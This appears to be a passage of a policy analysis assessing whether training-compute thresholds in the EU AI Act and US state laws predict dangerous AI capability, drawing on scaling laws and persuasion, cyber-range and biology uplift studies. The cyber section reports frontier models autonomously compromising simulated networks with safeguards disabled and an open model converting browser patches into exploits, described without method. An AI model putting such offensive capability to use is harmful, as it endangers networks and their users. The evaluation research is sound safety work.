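| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Proposals | No figure in Hashim and colleagues' comparison | No figure in their comparison |

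The American laws in the table use compute to identify the models and revenue to decide which developers have the strictest duties. None of them uses a capability test or a user count to decide who is covered. Their approach is close to a mixed design that Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider, in which a fact about a model triggers duties for the whole company.

A government can also act without a published trigger. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group ARI, reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise that approach. Officials who judge each model individually can consider abilities that no threshold measures. But a developer can't predict whether its model will pass, and outsiders can't tell whether the government treats competitors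 alike.

The choice between the European and American rules matters most for companies that are large in one respect and small in another. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that trains a chat model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has the full systemic-risk duties in the EU unless it rebuts the presumption, but the three state laws don't cover it. A laboratory with no revenue and a model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have the full duties in Europe and only the lighter ones in California. If a company with $50 billion in revenue trained an equally capable model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, it would be below both compute thresholds. Only designation by the Commission could bring that model into the EU's systemic-risk class, though Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover the company if it spent enough on research.

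In the American laws, the strictest duties apply only to large companies with large models. This keeps the number of companies small, but lets a developer escape those duties by falling below either threshold. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose the opposite approach to deciding who may have access to an AI system. They would rate each system on its capability, autonomy, field of use, and record of use and safety, then apply the strictest rating. Compute would set only a minimum. A similar rule for developers' duties would cover the efficient model from the $50 billion company, as long as somebody tested it, but would also require testing many more models that turn out to be harmless.

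## Whether training compute predicts dangerous capability

The EU, California, New York and Illinois all use training compute to identify models that might do large-scale harm. This makes sense only if more compute generally makes a model more capable, and if more capable models are also better at dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks. The AI Act's presumption is about high-impact capabilities, so strictly it depends only on the first assumption. But the duties in Article 55 are hard to justify unless more capable models are also more dangerous.

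### What scaling laws predict

A language model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, falls in a regular way as developers add compute. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law. In its simplest form,

L = k × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and k and α are constants that researchers estimate by training a series of models of different sizes. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP cuts the loss by the same percentage as going from 10^22 to 10^23, but takes a thousand times as much extra compute.

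A developer can use a scaling law to forecast the loss of a large model from small trial runs. However, each law holds only for models built in similar ways and trained on similar data. Cleaner data or a better training method changes the law's constants, so two developers with equal compute can reach different losses.

Loss is also an average over all kinds of text. If one token in 100,000 comes from virology, a model could go from hopeless to expert at virology while its average loss barely changed. Scores on particular tests don't follow loss in a simple way either. Denain (2025) reports in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, a page from Epoch AI, that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP struggled to beat random guessing on the science questions of GPQA-diamond. Above 10^24 FLOP, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute.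 On the maths problems of MATH level 5, the gain was about 17 points, but with much more scatter.

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that researchers have a poor record of predicting which skills will appear at which scale. If researchers can't predict this, legislators can't know in advance that a dangerous skill will appear at a given number of training operations.

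### How closely test scores follow compute

The most detailed statistics come from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b × log10(C) + period + developer + remainder

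Here y is the model's score as a fraction. The period term captures improvements in methods shared across the field, and the developer term captures each company's lasting advantages. The remainder is specific to the individual model. Because of the period term, b describes differences between models of roughly the same age.

The estimate of b is 0.79, which means that ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%, or from 20% to about 36%. Compute clearly predicts general ability, but not very precisely. It accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and for about 45% among models from ten major developers.

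Much of the remaining variation is between models from the same company. After accounting for period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. On that estimate, an efficient model trained with 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP could match an inefficient one from the same company trained with 10^25. Some of this spread probably comes from errors in the compute figures, or from developers tuning models for something other than MMLU-Pro.

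The same figures give a rough idea of how well compute ranks two models from one developer and period. If the remainders follow a bell curve, the model with more compute should score higher about:

- 63% of the time if it used twice as much compute
- 87% of the time if it used ten times as much
- 99% of the time if it used a hundred times as much

Training compute is a very good way to tell a frontier model from a student project, but it is little better than chance for judging which of two models, one just above 10^25 FLOP and one just below, has more dangerous capabilities.

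Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They took the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and used the equation to estimate how much of each score was due to compute. The result is good evidence that the progress between those two models depended on scale, but it does not mean that compute explains 80% to 90% of the differences between today's leading models. GPT-4.5 performed worse for its compute than OpenAI's other models tended to.

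Comparisons across years are harder to interpret, because later models usually have both more compute and better methods. In a chart that pools several years, some of the gains from better methods will look like gains from compute. The chart will also hide how newer models beat older ones with the same compute, as Denain found for DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3. A compute threshold that covers the leading models one year will cover a different sort of model two years later.

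### The missing figures for current models

Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which assumes no relationship between compute and performance. Any correlation between the index and compute would therefore not be built into the scores.

Outsiders can't properly calculate that correlation for the models that matter most. Compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, according to a discussion under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. For the same reason, Denain's trends leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model (trained to work through a problem at length before answering).

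Training compute seems to have become a weaker predictor of capability. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. Epoch AI also reports that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Erben and colleagues, who support compute thresholds, accept that pre-training compute has become a weaker guide to capability. But Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5, so the drop may have been temporary.

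### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker's best-known evidence is a set of cases in which smaller models outperformed much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having less than a twentieth of its parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model with fewer than 13 billion. Hooker's explanation is that cleaner data and better training techniques can make up for size.

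But training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. By the standard formula, Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Falcon 180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, took about 4 × 10^24. Falcon had more than 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. Gaps like this are common because developers now train small models on very large amounts of text. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that recent open models were trained on about 20 times as much data per parameter as 2022 research recommended for making the best use of compute.

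The cases in which a smaller model beat a larger one also compare models of different ages. Llama 3 came out about seven months after Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 nearly two years after BLOOM. The leaderboard comparison is between the best of many small models and all large models, including badly trained ones. This refutes the idea that a bigger model is always better, but it doesn't show that small models usually outperform large ones. Mertens and colleagues' results suggest that they usually don't when the models are of similar age and the gap in compute is large.

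Events since 2024 have borne out Hooker on one point. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models of a year earlier or less. The leading models had improved further by then, but a year is still a short delay for the Act. A chat model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could do most of what worried lawmakers about models above that threshold when they set it.

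### From general ability to particular dangers

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compared the rankings of models on 15 benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between those in different categories, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the models rank in the same order on both. These figures somewhat overstate the relationship, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

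The general index predicts most of its component benchmarks well, with a median correlation of 0.90, but Epoch AI found a correlation of only 0.46 for one of them. The leading models can also rank differently on a particular skill than on the general index. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest general score, 166 to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering.

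Some harms do grow with a model's size. Hooker cites research in which larger models produced more toxic text and memorised more of their training data, which can include private information. But these effects appear in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, so they are no reason to set a threshold there. When legislators chose compute, they mostly had more serious harms in mind, and researchers have studied three of these in some depth.

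### Persuasion

Persuasion is the harm for which researchers have come closest to varying only compute. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 models. A model tried to move each participant towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement out of 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference in opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

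To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers trained open models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters for conversation in the same way. Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.8 percentage points to the models' persuasive effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3. So larger models are more persuasive, other things being equal. But only the largest of these models used more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, so most of the evidence for the trend comes from models that the Act's presumption doesn't cover.

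Commercial models differ in more than compute, because each company trains its models further in its own way. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable trend among these models. The table shows the four models from their last experiment. The compute figures are estimates because the companies don't publish the actual amounts.

| Model | Estimated compute | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
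| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.62 points |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 11.76 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 10.51 points |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 9.05 points |

The most persuasive of the four models used about a twelfth as much compute as Grok-3. The two versions of GPT-4o are the same size and differ only in their later training, yet the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. At the overall trend of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to gain 3.5 points from scale alone.

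Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to make a small model more persuasive. At each turn, Llama 3.1 8B wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would change the participant's mind the most. This raised the effect from about 6 points to about 9, at least as large as the effect of the August version of GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, less than a tenth of the Act's threshold. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show that a small model can do this alone.

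Telling a model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, a larger gain than ten times the compute would bring. The methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate. A compute threshold is a poor way to identify models that could cause this harm, because a company or one of its customers can make changes after training that need little compute but increase persuasiveness more than a much larger training run would.

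### Cyberattacks

Hacking skill has grown much faster. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gives them tasks that require finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer system, and rates each task by how long an expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview then succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks in the test, each of which AISI estimated would take an expert more than eight hours.

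AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to take over without help. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which has stronger defences than earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also notes that no security team was defending the network, that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and that a set-up error gave the model a head start.

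A general score would hardly have predicted this. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra scores only four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain that takes less than four months at the recent rate of progress. One likely reason is that an attack requires a long series of successful steps. An earlier AISI range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete the range in about 3% of attempts, while a model with 99% accuracy per step would complete it in about 72%. A modest improvement in general ability can therefore turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. Training compute may help identify which models are getting close to that point, but it can't be used to tell when they will reach it.

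Hacking also involves several skills that don't all improve together. Irregular, a security company that tests models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model had a 100% success rate at finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models were about equal at avoiding detection, at 52% and 51%, and GPT-6 Astra did not break into fully hardened targets.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a similar split. On an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was much less clear that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Companies reported a far larger number of serious flaws after they got access to the model, but they were also spending far more on the search. The start-up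 AISLE said that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw already picked out is easier than finding it in a large program, so this is only weak evidence that small models could have found the flaws themselves.

Hacking ability also depends on what happens after the main training run. A later version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges at the time, which the version AISI tested earlier could not do. The amount of computation a user pays for makes an even clearer difference. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a test in which GPT-5.3 Codex, with a budget of two million tokens, could handle tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens and the same training compute, it could handle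 tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours.

How easily people can use a model without oversight can matter as much as how capable it is. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI in July 2026, found that the best open model, GLM-5.2, was about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months before. Its developer has little control over people who run their own copies. Epoch AI reported that by October the successor, GLM-5.3, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. An attacker might well prefer GLM-5.3 to a stronger model whose developer monitors its use.

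AISI and Epoch AI both track hacking skill by release date. No public study appears to relate the hacking skill of frontier models to their training compute. The skill has risen with general ability, which rises with compute, so compute probably plays some part. But nobody outside the companies can tell how much of this year's jump in skill came from larger training runs and how much from training the models specifically to write code and act as agents.

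### Biology

The best evidence in biology comes from a randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was harmless.

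The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), and they got further through the tasks at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

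The trial can't rule out that the models helped. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

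The trial still casts doubt on inferring danger from a model's capability. One of the available models was GPT-4.5, whose estimated compute is about 20 times the Act's threshold, and leading models were by then outscoring experts on written biology tests. Yet the group with access to the models had no clear advantage in the lab. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners couldn't recognise the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

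These results may be out of date, since the models are from mid-2025 and later ones are much stronger. The trial also excluded people with more than two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience, who might be better at spotting a model's mistakes. It didn't test specialised tools such as the protein model ESM3, whose danger is hard to predict from general capability. Everyone in the AI group could use the same models, so the trial can't show whether larger ones help more. For biology, the evidence that danger grows with training compute is therefore mostly indirect. Larger models contain more knowledge, and it is reasonable to expect that knowledge to become more useful as models make fewer mistakes.

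### A study that could decide the matter

Researchers could adapt the design of the persuasion experiments to study hacking. A developer would train a series of models in the same way on the same data, using from about 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP, and give them all the same later training. It would then make several versions of each model, some with extra training in hacking, some with better tools and some with a higher token limit. Outside testers would run every version on unpublished cyber ranges with the safeguards off.

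If success rose steeply with compute in every version, supporters of the threshold would have the evidence they now lack. If a model at 10^24 FLOP with extra training and good tools did as well as a plain one at 10^26, no compute threshold would be in the right place for this danger. The testers should also check whether compute still predicts success among models with similar general benchmark scores. If it doesn't, compute's only advantage over the score is that developers know it earlier.

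The tests would be cheap. AISI paid roughly $85 for a long run on a cyber range with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so ten runs on each of 30 versions would cost about $25,000 at that price. Training the largest models would cost far more, and only a few companies could do it. A biology trial would be slow and expensive because it would need many participants. If completion rates were as low as in the 2025 trial, each group would need roughly 300 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate, and every additional model size would need another group.

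The Commission's AI Office could do a rougher version without training any models. It should already receive compute figures for models above 10^25 FLOP, and it can test those models itself. For smaller open models, it could often estimate compute from published details. It could then compare models released within a few months of each other, though it could not control how developers had trained them.

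## Efficiency gains, computation after training and avoidance of the threshold

Anyone who repeated that comparison two years later would probably find strong models trained with less compute, because developers keep learning to get the same ability from less training. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, though better data may account for more of it than better algorithms. This trend is a problem for any fixed compute threshold, because one that covers the worrying models in one year will miss equally able models a few years later.

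How soon that happens depends on how fast the compute needed for a fixed ability falls. If it halves every h months, then after t months a developer needs

C = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

where C₀ is the compute needed at the start. If h is eight months, two years contain three halvings. Matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP would then take 10^25 ÷ 8, or 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP.

### How fast training gets cheaper

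The figure of eight months comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predict the text in two standard collections. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 14 months. Matching the 10^25 FLOP model two years later would take 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP at the 5-month end and 3 × 10^24 at the 14-month end. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out what developers have since learned about the later stages.

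More recent estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from late 2025, uses a capability score that combines many tests and assumes that

score = k × ln(C) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute improves a model's score when nothing else changes, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. This factor is very sensitive to k. The Llama 3.1 family alone gives a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

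Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal essay from 2026, reviews these studies and estimates efficiency gains of about 10× a year when training after pre-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. For each level of capability, the study takes the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fits a line through them. It then averages the slopes across levels, using weights that the author chose by judgement.

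| Estimate | Fall in compute needed, per year | Halving time | Compute needed two years later to match a 10^25 FLOP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | About 2.8 times | 8 months | 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 3.6 months | 10^23 FLOP |
| MIRI | 60 times | 2 months | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP |

The last row is hard to believe as a lasting trend. Trends fitted to only a handful of models can be absurdly steep. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, in a year. The slower estimate by Ho and colleagues is also still in use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October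 2026) includes it in its baseline and finds that the cost of running models has fallen at a similar rate, after excluding the effect of cheaper hardware.

An average rate may also be misleading, because efficiency gains seem to depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that compared language models trained with old and new methods at several scales. According to Epoch AI's account, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000. The switch to transformers accounted for 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale, and a better balance between model size and data accounted for most of the rest.

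If that is right, efficiency improves in occasional jumps and helps large training runs most. A developer with little compute would then gain less than the table suggests. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the factor of 20,000 depends on extrapolating by five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not test better data, which may help small models just as much.

### DeepSeek-V3

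The best-known model to benefit from this progress is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the standard formula its training took

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the compute that the Act sets as its threshold. V3 scored well above GPT-4o on the capability index that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed, although GPT-4o's estimated training compute was nearly 12 times as large. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which was built on V3, probably took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in all, if a fifth of the total went on the later stages of training.

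The result depends on which parameters are counted in the formula. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, and counting all of them would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold. The European Commission (2025) defines the parameter count in its formula as the total, but offers that formula only for "some dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, Erben and colleagues count the parameters active for each token, which matches the arithmetic the chips do.

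So the presumption did not apply to DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest open models of its day. The Act's underlying test, high-impact capabilities, might still have covered it. But OpenAI's reasoning models were already ahead, and a provider could have argued that DeepSeek-V3 did not match the most advanced models. At the rate of efficiency gains Ho and colleagues found, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 today with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

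### Does the frontier still use the most compute?

Supporters of the threshold accept that training is becoming more efficient, but argue that developers use the gains to train bigger models, so any threshold that once covered the most advanced models should continue to cover them. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models and says the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

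Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year, while better methods make each FLOP three times as effective. The leading developer's yearly gain is then equivalent to using 15 times as much compute with the old methods. A developer that stays at 10^25 FLOP gains only the threefold improvement. After two years its models are much better than before, but the leader, which started with perhaps ten times as much compute, now uses 250 times as much.

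The reply therefore works for a law about the most advanced models, which is how the Act defines high-impact capabilities, but not for a danger that begins at a fixed level of ability. A model that can help someone build a weapon is no less dangerous because a better model exists. Erben and colleagues list as unsettled whether the Act's threshold should show regulators what is coming or cover every model that reaches a certain ability.

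Recent models support the reply only in part, because the leading model with the most training compute has not always been the best. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute and matched Grok 4 with far less. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year "without much training compute growth".

For this autumn's leading models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the evidence is indirect. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Much of that money goes on serving customers and on experiments. But at 2024 rental prices, with chips running at 40% of their peak speed, even 1% of Anthropic's quarterly spending would buy more than 7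 × 10^25 FLOP. The main models of the leading American companies are therefore very likely above the Act's threshold. Only the companies know whether the best of these models also used the most compute.

### Abilities that do not come from pre-training

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) goes further than most critics, arguing that "training compute determines capability" is now false at the frontier because so much ability comes from what happens after training. The table shows how the Commission's count treats four developments that weaken the link between training compute and capability or make compute harder to track.

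| Development | Does the EU count include it? |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning after pre-training | Yes, including, on a natural reading, the attempts the model learns from; the training of separate reward models is left out |
| Computation when people use the model | No |
| Distillation | It includes training the small model and generating unpublished training text, but not training the large model |
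| Training spread over many sites | Yes, wherever the chips are |

Reinforcement learning and other late training are difficult to cover with a compute threshold because a little compute can make a large difference. In an example from Erben and colleagues, extra training that used about 2% of a 1.3-billion-parameter model's original compute raised its score on a set of school maths problems from 45% to 68%. According to one estimate in Epoch AI's review, early reasoning models gained as much on hard science and maths questions as they would have from ten times the training compute. Late training counts towards the total, but adding 2% or even 25% rarely moves a model across the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 would have needed additional compute equal to twice its pre-training compute to reach it. A company that trains somebody else's model in this way also stays far below the one-third rule for becoming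 its provider.

These gains are often narrow, though. A small model that has learned school maths this way doesn't become good at everything, and Erben and colleagues report that small models seem to lack larger models' flexibility across subjects. Late training is more likely to make a model below the threshold dangerous in one field than to make it as broadly capable as GPT-6.

People can get more from a finished model by using more computation when they run it, either to let it reason for longer or to try a task many times. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50). Repeated attempts help only when the user can recognise a success. A hacker can see whether a break-in has worked, but someone designing a toxin would need a laboratory to find out.

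Extra attempts need little computation. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so an attempt of ten million tokens with DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7 × 10^17 FLOP. Fifty such attempts would use roughly 1/90,000 of the compute used to train the model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of running models also improves about threefold a year, not counting cheaper hardware.

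Ansari suggests, as an illustration, that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons longer or samples repeatedly. The EU count leaves out computation after deployment because Recital 111 covers only activities before it. Including it would be hard, since a provider that has to notify the Commission before training cannot know how long its customers will let the model reason. The Commission can still take tools and autonomy into account when it designates a model.

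Governments could instead regulate heavy use directly, for example by making cloud companies check who runs very large jobs. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or limiting use and found commercial technology in production for 15 of them. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Someone who can retrain a downloaded model can also remove the controls built into it.

**Distillation**, which trains a small model on a large one's outputs, can take very little compute. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute.

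Suppose a company has Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens of training text, then trains a model with 30 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens that include this text. Writing the text takes 2 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 10^12, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24. The total under EU rules is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP if the company keeps the text private and 1.8 × 10^24 if it publishes it. Neither total includes the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train the large model, though that training contributed to the small model's ability.

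The omission makes sense because many companies may distil models from one large model, and adding its compute to each of theirs would put minor models into the systemic-risk class. Distillation also requires an existing stronger model, so it mostly spreads abilities that regulators have had a chance to see. Regulators have less chance to see them if the company that trained the stronger model keeps it in-house.

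Developers can split a training run across data centres, which each process part of the data and exchange updates. The Commission's hardware formula counts chips and hours regardless of where the chips are, so spreading the work doesn't lower the total. But it makes the total harder for outsiders to see, because each cloud company has records only of its own machines.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* covers several of the same weaknesses, including distillation, reward models and the tools that people attach to a finished model. It concludes that training compute has become a less reliable proxy but that policies based on it still have advantages over many alternatives. That seems a fairer conclusion than Ansari's, because scale still has an effect among comparable models in the persuasion experiments and benchmark data, though later training and heavy use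 can outweigh it.

### Honest efficiency and deliberate avoidance

A developer that trains a good model with little compute has done nothing wrong. DeepSeek had strong reasons to economise that were unrelated to the AI Act, since chips are expensive and American export controls limited which ones it could buy. Avoidance means making a choice that a company would not have made without the threshold. Some avoidance is legal, such as ending a training run early to stay under 10^25 FLOP, but reporting a false total is illegal.

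Outsiders will usually struggle to tell whether a developer reduced training compute for efficiency or to avoid legal duties. *Beyond Training* cites earlier work on four broad ways to reach frontier ability with less training compute than regulators assume when they set a threshold. Three of them reuse or extend existing models. Developers use all four for ordinary commercial reasons, so the choice of method is weak evidence of motive.

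A company's incentive to stay below the threshold depends on how far above it the company would otherwise be. Mertens and colleagues found a relationship between compute and MMLU-Pro scores which implies that cutting a planned run from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to just under 10^25 would lower an expected score of 50% to about 48%. Cutting a run from 10^26 to 10^25 would lower the same score to about 31%. Leading companies would therefore lose far too much performance by staying below the threshold, while a company just above it could escape the duties with almost no loss. Avoidance in the second case also harms the public least, because a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one at 9.9 × 10^24.

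It is hard to tell whether any company has sized a model to stay just below the threshold. In 2025 Erben and colleagues saw no evidence that combining models to hide compute would become common, but that is only one method of avoidance, and they wrote before the duties applied. A cluster of new models just under 10^25 FLOP that was not there before the Act would be better evidence. Economists use a similar test when they look for firms that stop growing just below a tax threshold. But there are so few models of that size, and so many with undisclosed compute, that even a real cluster might not be detectable. DeepSeek-V3 would not count as an example, because a company trying to stay just below the threshold could have used nearly three times as much compute.

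Erben and colleagues worry that, over time, any definition of what counts will reward designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose, and may steer researchers away from promising methods that need a lot of compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends closing loopholes by counting all the resources a developer uses on a model, including those for work that was not strictly needed to produce it. The Commission's narrower count excludes failed experiments and reward models. A broader count would be harder to game, but it would make a company that experiments a lot appear to have a more capable model.

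### Checking what companies declare

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) found that the EU, American and British approaches all relied on companies' own reports, with no independent technical way to verify them. Several partial checks exist, and they work best in combination.

One check is to compare the two ways of counting compute. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips for DeepSeek-V3. If each chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of it, the cluster would need 47 days for 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and 141 days for 10^25. Most large training runs take two to four months, so the declared cluster size fits the lower total better. The check isn't conclusive, because 8-bit arithmetic could cut the 141 days to about 70, which is within the usual range.

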